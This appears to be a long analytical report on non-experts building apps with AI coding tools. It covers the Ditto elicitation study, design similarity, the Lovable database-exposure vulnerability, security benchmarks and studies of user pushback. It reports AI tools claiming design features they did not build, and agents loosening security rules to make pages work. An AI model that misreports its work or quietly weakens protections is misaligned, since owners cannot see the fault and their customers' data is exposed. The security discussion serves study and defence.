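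People who are asked what they would change will usually find something, so these participants would not have made all 332 complaints on their own. They also gave reasons for keeping quiet. One participant explained that he associated shadows and rounded edges with finished products, so it did not occur to him that he could change anything. Plain boxes would have looked unfinished to him. Another said that once he had seen the result, his thinking settled on it and he could imagine nothing better.

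Participants also worried that a small request would change everything. The man who had mentioned shadows and rounded edges was afraid the model would misinterpret "here" and redesign the whole page, so he preferred to "just target big things". Another had asked for an addition to an interface, received a rebuilt one, and concluded that editing was not available. These people could have said what they wanted but thought it too risky. Being able to return to an earlier version, as the Zurich students could, reduces the risk but doesn't make the model less likely to change the rest of the page.

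A user who stops writing to the app builder therefore doesn't necessarily like the page. She may dislike the chart but say nothing because she fears losing the calendar.

### Rough sketches and choices on the page

Kim and colleagues propose building elicitation, meaning any method of drawing out wishes a user has not expressed, into the interface. The most familiar method is a text question from the model, but their prototype, Ditto, has twelve techniques. Some come before the finished page, such as a written plan or a rough sketch of the layout. Others appear on the page itself: a question mark beside a component, an empty slot for a possible addition, a set of alternatives to choose from, or a tint on a value the system has assumed. On the booking page, a tint could show that the model had made up the two-hour limit for each table, and the owner could correct the number directly on the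 page.

Ditto first generates a page without any marks. A model then lists the decisions behind the page and drops those that the user specified or that follow a clear convention. For each remaining decision, the system chooses how to raise it: how finished the page should look, how noticeable the mark should be, how much to ask at once, how often to ask again, how hard to press for an answer, and how precisely to point at the part in question. A mark disappears once the user has dealt with it.

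In the first study, 12 people each used Ditto for a learning task, a writing task and a planning task of their own choosing. Eight had formal education in design or in building web interfaces. Ditto showed them 330 marks, and they acted on 139, or 42 percent. They rated 169 preferences and said that 63 percent had come from seeing a mark rather than already being on their mind.

These preferences may have been real discoveries, or participants may have just accepted suggestions. When participants acted on a preference at a mark, they picked one of the system's alternatives 79 percent of the time. One participant said they would probably have been satisfied with the page as it was if they hadn't seen the alternatives. The extra choices may have given that person a better page, or only made them dissatisfied with a good one. Nobody checked whether participants still wanted the changes a week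 later.

The marks seem to have eased the fear that one request would alter everything. Several participants said a mark attached to one component made it clear what would change, and a woman who normally never asked for changes to generated interfaces said she could here. Rough sketches had the effect the earlier interviews suggested. People acted on 47 percent of them, and one participant said an unfinished state is psychologically easier to overturn. However, another regretted using a sketch for a task that was mostly about information.

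Showing alternatives was the most popular technique; nine people wanted more of it and nobody wanted to drop it. The least popular was a squiggle that signaled uncertainty without proposing anything, which six of 11 people voted to remove. This makes sense for someone who has not yet formed a preference, because the squiggle leaves her to come up with the answer. People responded more often to more noticeable marks (50 percent, compared with 37 percent for quiet ones), but they rarely responded to a mark that came back after they had passed over it once.

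Even with all these marks, participants never told the system about eleven preferences they had mentioned aloud. One person thought that several tabs could be merged but was "too lazy to edit that". The system can also ask about the wrong things, and participants often cared more about the quality of its questions than the number.

Kim and colleagues conclude that responses to being asked depend more on the person than on the task. The person accounted for 43 percent of the variation in how welcome the marks felt, and the task for 4 percent. But the study had only 36 sessions, three for each person, and averages of three sessions will differ a good deal by luck. If neither the person nor the task made any difference, we would still expect the shares to be about

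person: 11/35 ≈ 31 percent

task: 2/35 ≈ 6 percent

because there were 12 people and only three tasks. None of the differences were statistically significant. There is better evidence in the finding that people who welcomed the marks in their first two sessions also tended to welcome them in their third (a rank correlation of .69).

Participants' choices about the pages themselves did not carry over in this way. One participant chose a weekly calendar for one page and a list of badges for the next. This is compatible with the stable tastes that Peng and colleagues found, because a person can consistently favor readable screens and still need a calendar for one purpose and a list for another. Kim and colleagues also could directly compare only six pairs of choices.

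Three of the 12 participants then used Ditto for their own tasks over three or four days. From the fourth session on, it adjusted its marks to a profile of how each person liked to be asked. All three recognized themselves in their profiles and wanted to keep one profile for all tasks, with small adjustments. Their earlier sessions were not much better than the group's average at predicting whether they would act on a mark, but for two of them, those sessions did help predict whether they would like it. One man wanted more questions because he couldn't otherwise tell whether the system was looking things up on the internet.

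Neither study compared Ditto with an interface without marks, or measured whether people ended up with pages that served their purposes better. The studies are reasonable evidence that people can discover and express more preferences when they have something on the page to react to, but it is still unknown whether they reject fewer pages as a result.

### When the alternatives look alike

Choosing between alternatives works only if the alternatives differ. In the booking example, a page with ten independent defaults had about a 0.35 chance of suiting the owner completely. If she could choose from four pages whose defaults were also independent of one another, the chance that at least one suited her would be

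1 − 0.65⁴ ≈ 0.82

If all four pages shared the same defaults and differed only in color, the figure would still be 0.35. Asking a different company's tool for another version won't help much either if the tools make similar choices.

*Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) compares 120 interfaces that ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, Vercel v0 and Bolt generated from the same 24 requests. For each request, the study compared screenshots of the five results in pairs, measuring differences in overall look (with an image model), color distribution and layout. The table shows which tools were closest and furthest apart on average. Lower numbers mean more similar pages, and each row has its own scale.

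| Measure | Most similar tools | Least similar tools |
|---|---|---|
| Overall look | Claude and v0: 0.119 | ChatGPT and Firebase Studio: 0.151 |
| Color | Claude and v0: 20.6 | Bolt and ChatGPT: 39.7 |
| Layout | Bolt and Claude: 0.181 | ChatGPT and Claude: 0.211 |

The close numbers in those rows don't establish that the tools converge in look and layout, although Imteyaz and colleagues read them that way. They show only that no two tools are much more alike than any other two, which could also be true of five tools with distinct styles. Showing that the pages are unusually alike would require a comparison, such as pages by five human designers for the same requests, which the researchers acknowledge they didn't have. They also told every tool to work without external design libraries or frameworks, which may have reduced the variety.

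Similarity among generated pages would not be surprising, though, because websites were already becoming more alike before language models could build them. Imteyaz and colleagues cite a study by Goree and colleagues, which found that the differences between website layouts shrank by more than 30 percent after 2007, largely because developers were using the same ready-made frameworks.

The tools also explain their designs, often in a professional designer's language, and the main purpose of the study was to check these explanations. The researchers collected every claim specific enough to test, such as a three-column grid or a dark mode switch. Two people then examined each page and gave each claim 1 point if the tool had fully implemented it, half a point if it had partly implemented it, and 0 if it had not. The average was 0.75. Imteyaz and colleagues describe this as roughly a quarter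 of the claims going unimplemented, but a tool that fully implemented two claims and partly implemented two others would also score 0.75. Claude had the highest average (0.87) and Firebase Studio the lowest (0.53). Claims about function averaged 0.66, compared with 0.81 for claims about style.

A tool can describe its page truthfully and still build one that lacks what the user needs. Each request implied two principles of good design without naming them, and evaluators checked whether the page followed them. The average score was 0.54. ChatGPT scored highest, at 0.73, while Claude, which was the best at building what it had described, scored 0.54. The functional tasks, which included a reservation page much like the owner's, implied principles such as showing users what the system is doing, letting them undo a step, and helping them recover from errors. Across all five tools, the pages followed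 such principles in only 9 of 80 cases, six of them from ChatGPT.

The owner can see whether a page has three columns, but she is less likely to test what happens when a customer mistypes a date. An explanation that mentions careful error handling may therefore reassure her about a part she cannot judge at a glance. Imteyaz and colleagues did not test how readers respond to the explanations, so we don't know how often this happens. They also did not measure how often the tools described a page as specially suited to its users, so the idea that tools present a standard page as a tailored one is plausible but unproven.

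### Showing the model a picture

The owner who wants her page to feel like her dining room may find it easier to show that feeling in a picture than to describe it. For *Good from Afar, But Far from Good* (2025), Nielsen Norman Group, a company that researches and teaches interface design, tested design tools, vibe coding tools and general chatbots on a real project, the redesign of a profile page for people taking its online courses. The tools received three levels of instruction. The simplest gave the context and goals of the page. A more detailed one also specified components, visual style and how the page should respond to the user. The fullest added a photo of a hand-drawn sketch, an image of a finished design, and a link to a design file in Figma, a program that professional designers use.

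Nielsen Norman Group concluded that more specific instructions and pictures improved the results, but that none of the tools matched its own designers without extensive human guidance. The test covered only one page, and the firm was comparing the results with a version its own designers had made. The test is also more than a year old, so the tools may have improved.

Unlike the restaurant owner, the evaluators also had an image of the finished page to give the model. Someone who can supply that image has already decided on the layout, colors and wording, which is much of the design work, and the model then has to reproduce those decisions. That is useful to a designer who wants working code, but a non-expert who could make such an image would have had little trouble describing the page.

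She could still draw boxes on the back of a menu and photograph them. The sketch would show where the calendar and the button should go and leave the colors open. A screenshot of another restaurant's website specifies everything visible, including things she doesn't care about. If she sends one for its colors and lettering, the model may copy the layout too. Adding a sentence about what she likes in it would remove most of the ambiguity, and is much easier than describing the colors.

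However, a still picture can't show how a page should behave. Of the 332 changes that Kim's participants wanted, 123 were about behavior, so even a perfect picture of the page they had in mind would have left out more than a third of the changes. A picture also wouldn't show what should happen when two customers want the same table.

Another article from the company, *Prompt to Design Interfaces*, recommends precise visual keywords, reference designs, code samples and mock data (realistic content for the page). Keywords and code suit people with some training, but the owner already has realistic content. If she pastes in last Saturday's bookings, including the party of twelve, the model will have evidence against limiting parties to eight, a limit she would never have thought to mention.

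People who give the model more material may still need to interpret it themselves. In *Can AI Generate Good Designs from Raw User Data?* (Nielsen Norman Group, November 2026), Megan Chan and Rachel Banawa found that AI produced better designs from summarized findings and recommendations than from raw user comments alone. A business owner with fifty emails from annoyed customers would probably do better to read them herself and tell the model, "People want to change their booking without telephoning us."

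## Security and business rules that non-experts do not know to state

The restaurant owner can reject a booking page that looks ugly, but she can't see that one of its defaults lets anyone with the link read the list of bookings. In 2025, two employees of a Lovable competitor found faults of this kind in 170 apps that people had built with Lovable.

### How an app can look right while strangers read its data

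Lovable writes the part of an app that runs in the visitor's browser. The data usually sits in a separate database service, most often Supabase, and the browser requests it directly. Every visitor's browser uses the same public key, so the key identifies the app and not the person. Matt Palmer, who discovered the fault, explains in *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) that these apps rely entirely on row-level security, which is a set of database rules that determine which rows of a table each person can read or change.

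Suppose the restaurant's table of bookings has two rows, one for Ruth and one for Omar, each with a customer ID, name, phone number and time. A sensible rule allows access to a row only if its customer ID matches that of the logged-in user. The table below compares access with and without this rule.

| Who sends the request | What it asks for | Result with no rule | Result with "own rows only" |
|---|---|---|---|
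| Ruth, using the page | Ruth's bookings | Ruth's booking | Ruth's booking |
| Omar, using the page | Omar's bookings | Omar's booking | Omar's booking |
| Ruth, after editing the request | All bookings | Both bookings | Ruth's booking |
| A stranger who has not logged in | All bookings | Both bookings | Nothing |

An owner who tries out the page will send only the first two requests, which give the same results in both versions. But anyone who knows how to inspect a page's network traffic can send the other two.

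The right rule also depends on the restaurant. "Own rows only" would hide the bookings from the staff, so they need their own rule, and someone has to specify who counts as staff. Row-level rules apply to whole rows, so if the public calendar reads the bookings to find free tables, the rule that allows this also exposes the names and telephone numbers in those rows. Palmer recommends moving such details to a separate table, which the owner could hardly have thought to request.

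### The scan of 1,645 apps

On 20 March 2025, Palmer changed one request to Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turns LinkedIn profiles into personal websites, and obtained the email addresses of about 500 users. He and a colleague, Kody Low, then wrote a script that visited the homepages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase, recorded the data requests each page made, and repeated each request, asking for all the data. Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) reports 303 unprotected endpoints across 170 projects, about 10.3 percent of those tested. The exposed data included phone numbers, payment details and keys that would let a stranger use paid services at the owner's expense.

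The script didn't log in or scan pages beyond the homepage, so it probably missed some exposed data. The showcase was also not a random sample of Lovable apps.

Palmer and Low both worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, which is a reason for caution about their account of how Lovable behaved. The exposure itself, however, has independent support. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025), a report for the news site Semafor, says that an engineer at Palantir posted on 14 April that he had extracted home addresses and personal debt amounts from Lovable sites in 47 minutes.

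According to Palmer, Lovable first denied that Linkable had a problem, then acknowledged his email about the wider scan but gave no substantive reply. Albergotti reports that in April the company told users that what they built was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", while suggesting a human security review for sensitive data. On 24 April it released a scanner that checked whether an app's tables had row-level security but not whether the rules were adequate, so a rule letting everyone read everything would have passed.

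Palmer returned to Linkable in May. The site now had some protection, but it failed when he removed the part of the request that identified a user, and he added a record marking himself as a paying customer. Palmer says a Lovable employee maintained this site, so inexperienced users can't be the whole explanation.

The vulnerability became public on 29 May as CVE-2025-48757. The Spanish government's entry, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. The American entry, NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), marks it as disputed because Lovable maintains that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data. Lovable also said publicly that its security was not yet as good as it wanted.

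### Lovable and its competitors in late 2026

The problem persisted after the scanner was introduced. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) describes a study by the security firm Crissy Field and the newspaper Handelsblatt of Lovable projects archived between December 2025 and September 2026. Of the 34,545 projects that used Supabase, 24,664 sent database records to visitors who had not logged in. Many of those records were presumably meant to be public, such as menus or opening hours. But in 7,403 projects, or 21 percent of those using Supabase, the records included email addresses. This figure is not directly comparable with the 10.3 percent from 2025, because the two studies sampled different projects and counted different things.

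In April 2026, a researcher showed that a fault in Lovable itself let anyone with a free account retrieve source code and database credentials from other people's public projects. The owners could not have prevented this by writing more detailed prompts. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* recounts how the company first called the exposure intentional, then blamed its documentation and the firm handling its vulnerability reports, and finally issued a partial apology. According to Rapidevelopers, an agency that advises Lovable users, the company later said it had fixed the fault within two hours of fully understanding it and had made nearly all public projects private.

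Other tools have similar problems. In November 2026 the security firm Claroc reported that 35,578 apps made with Grok's Build mode opened without a login. Many were harmless, but others exposed a hospital staff roster and an intensive care patient's clinical briefing (Popular AI, 2026, *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers*).

The most promising change is that, since 30 October 2026, Supabase no longer makes new tables available to browsers automatically, according to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*. Existing tables keep their current access. A person or coding agent now has to open each new table deliberately, which should prevent tables from being open by oversight, but an agent can still open one too widely to get a page working. According to Lovable's *Blog*, Lovable bought Sutro in September 2026 to help people see how the software they are building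 works.

### Business rules that run and give the wrong answer

A working page can also hide faults unrelated to security. Researchers at DAPLab, a Columbia University lab, built more than 15 apps with Claude, Cline, Cursor, v0 and Replit, and published their findings in January 2026. They recorded every failure and sorted the hundreds they found into nine patterns.

The two patterns closest to a misunderstanding of intent are mismatches in the interface and in business logic, meaning the rules and calculations particular to a business. In the interface example, a user asks for a calendar displayed as a grid, and the agent puts the right dates in a single vertical line, an error anyone would notice.

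The business example is harder to spot. A shop gives 10 percent off orders over $40, but the agent applies the discount only to individual items that cost more than $40. If the owner tests the shop with one $50 item, the total is $45 under either rule. With two items at $25 and $30, the correct total is

($25 + $30) × 0.9 = $49.50

and the agent's version charges $55. The owner will find the mistake only if she happens to try a basket of cheaper items and checks the arithmetic.

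In both examples, the user stated the requirement and the agent got it wrong, so neither is evidence that unstated requirements cause failures. But a stated rule usually has unstated details. The shop's owner has not said whether an order of exactly $40 qualifies, whether delivery counts toward the total, or whether customers can combine the discount with a voucher. She probably has an answer to each question and would give it if someone asked.

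Three of the other patterns are mostly bugs, such as an app losing the order of a to-do list, looking up a record with the wrong identifier, or calling an outside service with a made-up key. Two more, duplicated code and the assistant losing track of a growing codebase, mainly make the app harder to change later, though the second can also break features that used to work. Unstated requirements matter more in the last two patterns, security and error handling. Few people think to ask for a message when something fails. In one DAPLab example, a journal app fails to write a summary and shows "Generating…" indefinitely, while the error appears only in a developer log.

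DAPLab considers errors in business logic and error handling the most serious and common, partly because they are often silent. But it did not publish counts for each pattern, and it chose the apps and wrote the prompts itself, so the study is better evidence that these failures occur than of how often they do.

### Whether asking for security helps

Benchmarks can measure how often agents add protections that nobody requested. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (October 2026) took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one, and asked agents to write it again. They removed code at three scales, from a single function to a large part of the program, for a total of 450 tasks. The instructions described in detail what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a real attack on it succeeded.

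In one task, an agent had to write a service that imports files from an archive. Kimi-K3 wrote 207 lines and tested them with its own 33 checks. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests, because it read the files in a way that could run commands an attacker had hidden in them. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a safe version of the same file reader and passed every test.

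Depending on which of the six models wrote them, 73.6 to 91.3 percent of the programs worked. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of programs that were both working and secure, at 25.1 percent. The researchers then reran four of the other models with one extra sentence that asked them to make the code secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Working and secure | With the extra sentence |
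|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the models, this is a large gain from adding one sentence, and the share of working code fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. A non-expert could add the sentence without understanding it. But more than half of the programs still failed.

The reminder helped least with the kind of fault found in the Lovable apps. Without it, the six models together produced working code that avoided information exposure, meaning the release of data that should stay private, in only 0.7 percent of attempts. With eight such vulnerabilities, three scales and six models, that is

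0.007 × 8 × 3 × 6 ≈ 1

success in 144 attempts. The rate stayed near the bottom even with the reminder. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the nature of the protection. A check that keeps a program within its own memory is part of writing good code anywhere, but which data to withhold is a policy, and the instructions never stated it. Eight vulnerabilities are too few for a precise estimate, but the explanation fits the booking page, where "make it secure" doesn't tell the model who works at the restaurant. "Only my staff can see all the bookings" does. The researchers did not test instructions of that kind.

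An earlier benchmark had less encouraging results for security instructions. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 4 Sonnet with a general security reminder from the start, and 11.8 percent of its solutions both worked and were secure. Naming the exact type of weakness to avoid raised this only to 15.1 percent. Newer agents do better on a leaderboard based on the same benchmark. According to a conference abstract from Open Source Summit Europe (2026), some of them produce working code more than 80 percent of the time, but the best security score is 29 percent.

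Both benchmarks use tasks where human programmers had made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues favored the harder ones, so these scores do not show how likely an ordinary booking page is to be secure. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited 200 publicly deployed apps built almost entirely with Claude Code or Lovable and found at least one vulnerability in 91 percent of them. About two thirds of the vulnerabilities were high or critical severity. Better prompts and security-focused tools reduced the number of vulnerabilities but did not eliminate them.

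### Who should supply the missing rule

Lovable's position in the vulnerability record is that the customer is responsible. This has some merit, because a company that hosts millions of apps can't easily tell a public directory from a leaked customer list when both are tables of names and telephone numbers. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), the security firm Red Access reported in May 2026 that about 5,000 apps were exposing sensitive corporate data, and the app builder Base44 replied that the owners of two of the apps had deliberately made them public.

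The opposing view is that a competent builder adds such protections without being asked, just as an electrician earths a restaurant's wiring without the owner having to request it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, took this view of Lovable in 2025. He told Semafor that novices cannot be expected to audit low-level security settings, and that a tool that makes publishing easy should also make accidental exposure hard. A year later, when Red Access found exposed apps built with Replit, he told Axios that users choose whether an app is public and can change the setting with one click.

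Masad had an obvious interest in both answers, but they may be consistent. Most people can understand a switch labelled "public" or "private" if they notice it, but someone who doesn't know that the browser connects to the database won't understand a row-level rule. Red Access also told Axios that some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed the setting, so an owner could have published her data without choosing to.

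Lovable's customers needed correct row-level rules because Lovable had chosen a design that depended on them. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Albergotti that web apps should not normally let users reach the database at all. Instead, the application should decide what each person may see and fetch only that.

It therefore makes more sense for the builder than the owner to be responsible for protections that almost every owner would want, such as keeping customers' telephone numbers from strangers. But only the owner can say who is on her staff or whether the waiters should see customers' numbers. The builder has to ask her about such things, preferably by talking about waiters rather than database rules.

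### Why rejection cannot correct a fault the user cannot see

Trying an app and sending it back for changes works when the user can see a bad version behave differently from a good one. The two versions of the booking page differ only in how they respond to requests that the owner never sends. She could reject ten versions for their colors, opening hours and cancellation policy, and the eleventh might still release every customer's telephone number.

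The benchmark gives an idea of how little rejection helps. GPT-5.6-Sol produced working code in 89.1 percent of tasks, and code that was both working and secure in 24.7 percent. A user who rejected every program that didn't work, and accepted all the others, would end up with secure programs only

24.7 / 89.1 ≈ 28 percent

of the time. Rejecting the broken programs hardly improves her chances, because nearly all the insecure ones work.

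Rejection can even make security worse. Staff complain when a rule is so strict that the booking list appears empty, but nobody complains about a rule that is too loose, because everything works. An agent that responds only to complaints will therefore tend to loosen the rules, and the owner will see each change as a repair. This is also an argument for strict defaults like the one Supabase introduced in October, because owners can notice and report the problems they cause.

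## How often users push back, and whose sessions succeed

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-chat* that users object to something the agent has just done in nearly half of their prompts to coding agents. These objections cover only the faults users notice.

The Stanford researchers got their records from Entire, an open-source tool that saves the transcript of each coding session alongside the project's code. Entire also records which lines of each commit (a saved set of changes) came from the person and which from the agent. The researchers collected sessions from public projects whose developers had chosen to switch it on. By September 2026 the collection contained almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 prompts, from 589 users. About 69 percent of the sessions were with Claude Code.

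These users are open-source developers who adopted a new tool early, and about 16 percent of the sessions come from Entire's own project. Most can presumably read code, so they can catch mistakes the restaurant owner would miss.

### What counts as pushback

A language model classified each prompt as pushback or not, based on the prompt and the conversation before it. Pushback included corrections ("you changed the wrong file"), rejections ("undo that") and failure reports ("it's still crashing"). In Claude Code sessions, 45.7 percent of prompts were pushback. Users also interrupted the agent's work in 4.5 percent of turns, which brings the total to about half.

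Claude Code asked a clarifying question in about 3 percent of turns, so users pushed back about 15 times for every question it asked. Across all agents, questions were more common after prompts about writing or changing code (6.8 percent of turns) than after prompts about understanding or testing it (2.7 percent). Baumann and colleagues seem to have counted only uses of a built-in question tool, so their count would miss a question typed at the end of an ordinary reply.

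Pushback is an imperfect measure of unstated requirements. Under the labelling instructions, "actually, let's do X instead" counts as a correction even if the user simply had a better idea. A user who wanted a blue button from the start but didn't mention it might later write "change the button color to blue", which counts as ordinary progress. The 46 percent therefore includes some changes of mind and leaves out many politely worded fixes.

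The labels are also rough. Two people who labelled the same 90 prompts agreed 94 percent of the time on whether a prompt was pushback. The model that labelled the whole collection, a small one chosen partly for its low cost, matched the human labels on 79 of 100 test prompts. If all its errors were false alarms, the true rate of pushback would be about 25 percent, and if they were all misses, it would be about 67 percent. If the model was equally likely to mislabel either kind of prompt, the true rate p satisfies

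0.79p + 0.21(1 − p) = 0.457

which gives p ≈ 0.43. The published figure may well be about right, but the decimal place means nothing.

The pushback rate is also a share of prompts rather than of users. The collection averages about 13 prompts per session, and a session with 100 prompts counts a hundred times as much as a session with one. A few long, frustrating sessions could account for much of the pushback, even if many short ones went smoothly.

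When the researchers grouped similar prompts by topic, 74 percent of those about user interfaces were pushback. That tied for the highest rate among 20 topics, with a topic that came mostly from Entire's own project. We would expect this if people have different tastes in screens and discover them by looking. But a misplaced button is also easier to object to than a loose database rule, so low pushback on other topics doesn't show that the agent did better work there.

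### How much pushback comes from vague requests

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for the causes of pushback in 20,574 sessions. The sessions came from the first release of SWE-chat, from April 2026, and a larger collection from another logging tool. A model identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer had objected and assigned causes to each based on the conversation.

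| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent did not follow a clear instruction | 36.5% |
| The conversation does not reveal the cause | 26.9% |
| The request was underspecified | 15.4% |
| The agent acted before learning enough about the project | 11.1% |
| The agent did more than the user had asked | 9.5% |
| The agent lost track of something from earlier | 4.3% |
| The agent's usual practice overrode an explicit instruction | 2.4% |

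The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some episodes have two causes. If none of the unclear episodes came from underspecified requests, the true share for underspecification would be 15 percent, and if all of them did, it would be about 42 percent. Among the episodes with a known cause, it was about

15.4 / (100 − 26.9) ≈ 21 percent

More than a third of the episodes involved something the developer had said clearly, so a longer request would probably not have prevented them. These figures are evidence against the idea that users mostly reject results because they didn't say enough.

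Underspecification mattered more when the agent misread what the developer wanted, contributing to 44 percent of those episodes. For example, one developer asked for pagination (splitting a long list into pages). The agent built a list that kept loading as the user scrolled, which was a reasonable reading of the request, but the developer had wanted page numbers.

The 15 percent figure may be too low for non-experts. Developers usually work on existing projects, where the agent can find many of the unstated requirements in the code, but an agent starting a new booking page has only the owner's one-sentence request. Tang and colleagues also counted only visible objections, so they might have missed a requirement that the user calmly added in the next prompt. Cause was one of the hardest things to label. The two human annotators agreed 65 percent of the time, and the model matched their agreed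 answer 72 percent of the time.

### Vague requesters and expert nitpickers

Baumann and colleagues also had a model classify the user's behaviour in each session as that of an expert nitpicker, a vague requester or a mind changer, or as "other". Expert nitpickers have a stable goal and precisely correct how the agent carries it out. Vague requesters describe the goal broadly and leave many decisions to the agent. Mind changers change the goal partway through.

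Nitpickers were the most common type. In vibe coding sessions they made up 36.7 percent and mind changers 4.6 percent, which leaves

100 − 36.7 − 4.6 = 58.7 percent

for vague requesters and "other" together. Neither of these can be larger than 36.7 percent, since nitpickers were the largest group, so vague requesters made up between 22 and 37 percent of vibe coding sessions.

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,530 sessions in which developers used a commercial coding assistant, deployed internally, to change code. About 53 percent opened with a clear symptom and no theory about the cause, such as "Exported dates are one day early." A non-expert could write that sentence too, because it describes only what the program did. So fewer than half of the sessions could have opened with a vague description of the problem.

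The label "vague requester" covers more than vague requests. It is defined to include only users who do not correct the agent in detail, and under the labelling instructions it also applied to people who mostly typed short commands or picked from options. A developer who approved a careful plan by typing "yes" could count as a vague requester. If the restaurant owner followed her one-sentence request with a dozen precise corrections about opening hours and table sizes, she could count as an expert nitpicker. The model's labels matched the human labels in 69 of 100 test sessions.

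Expert nitpickers also leave a lot unsaid at the start. In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) analyzed thousands of SWE-chat messages and described these users as brief, direct and likely to add requirements as they go. They then had agents work on 75 programming tasks with a simulated user who behaved this way. The best models completed about half of the tasks when given all the requirements at the start, but only about a quarter when the simulated user revealed them gradually.

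The nitpicker's habits explain only a little of this drop. With a simpler simulated user, who gave the requirements when the agent asked for them, the two best models still completed only 29 percent of the tasks. Agents seem to do worse whenever requirements arrive during a conversation. Raghavendra and colleagues found that coding mistakes caused about a third of the failures, and about another third happened because the agent forgot requirements the user had stated. Misunderstandings and bad assumptions caused about 14 percent.

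It is still unclear whether vague requesters get worse results than the other types. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) simulated all three types on 11 tasks. The agent fixed the intended fault in two tasks for the nitpicker, two for the mind changer and one for the vague requester, a difference too small to be evidence either way.

### What happens to the code

SWE-chat classifies a session as vibe coding if the agent wrote at least 99 percent of the committed code, whether or not the user read it. By this definition, vibe coding grew from under 20 percent of sessions in February 2026 to over 50 percent in recent months. The table compares vibe coding sessions with those in which the agent wrote some or none of the committed code.

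| | Agent wrote none | Agent wrote some | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 25.0% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Agent's code that survived into commits | | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Median cost per 100 committed lines | $1.33 | $0.92 | $2.71 |
| Vulnerabilities introduced per 1,000 lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Of the code that agents wrote, 59.4 percent ended up in commits. Users deleted or left out about 30 percent, and agents themselves replaced most of the rest. The researchers checked 100 of the deletions by hand. In 92 of them, nothing like the deleted code appeared in the commit, so users had not just moved or rewritten it.

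Code survived more often in vibe coding sessions, which could mean that it was better or that users checked it less. Survival would be even weaker evidence of quality for a non-expert's code. The restaurant owner can't delete a line she doesn't like, so if she accepts the page, she accepts all the code behind it, including any that controls who can see the bookings.

Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, nearly four times the rate of commits written by people alone. The researchers counted new vulnerabilities by running Semgrep, which searches code for known dangerous patterns, on each project before and after every commit.

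Some of these findings are more serious than others. A third of all the findings in the study came from a single rule about automated build scripts that rely on outside code that can change. A search for dangerous patterns would also probably miss a fault like the missing database rule in the Lovable apps. People may also choose vibe coding for different kinds of projects, so the comparison doesn't show that the same project would have been safer if a person had written it.

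### Why most sessions still count as successes

Although users objected in half of all turns, 87.5 percent of SWE-chat sessions scored at least 50 out of 100 for success, and the average was 73. A model read each whole conversation and assigned the score. Fifty is a low threshold, since under the scoring instructions a session could receive it for making real progress while leaving a significant part of the work unfinished or defective.

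Users often get what they want by pushing back, so a session with pushback can still succeed. The restaurant owner who tries the page and writes "we're closed on Mondays" will probably have a better page a minute later. Tang and colleagues found that about 90 percent of their episodes wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust but did not damage the project. A user who has to make ten such corrections may still feel that her time was poorly spent.

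The scores probably make the agents look more successful than they were. If a user gives up and discards everything, there is no commit, and the session never enters the collection. Baumann and colleagues calculated what would happen if 20 percent of all sessions had disappeared in this way and each deserved a zero:

0.8 × 73.2 ≈ 58.6

They also told the model not to penalize the agent because a request was vague. That is fair to the agent, but it makes the score a poor measure of how much vagueness harms the user. An agent that made sensible guesses from a one-sentence request could get a high score for a page the user didn't want.

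### Which Claude Code users succeed

SWE-chat has too few users outside software development to show how they fare. Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people was large enough to include many more of them. In that study, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

A model rated the user's expertise in each session on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or the other way round. The rating applies to the user's expertise in the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

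Another model judged whether the user had succeeded, partly succeeded or failed. A session counted as a "verified success" only if it also had hard evidence, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the work, or the user's explicit confirmation of the result. Anthropic compared sessions that matched in type of work, estimated value, subject and month, and separated users in software jobs from everyone else.

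| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

"Abandoned" means the session failed and produced no code. Verified success after trouble rose from 4 percent for novices to 15 percent for experts. Most of the improvement in the table is between novices and intermediates, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit.

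Novices also got less work out of each prompt. A typical novice prompt led to about five actions by Claude, compared with 12 for an expert. This may seem surprising, because Claude took more actions per turn when it made most of the planning decisions, and we might expect novices to leave those decisions to it. Much of the difference comes from the tasks that people choose. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind and value of the work, among other things, each step up the five-point scale added about 9 percent more actions. The four steps from novice to expert therefore add

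1.09⁴ − 1 ≈ 41 percent

whereas the unadjusted difference is 140 percent.

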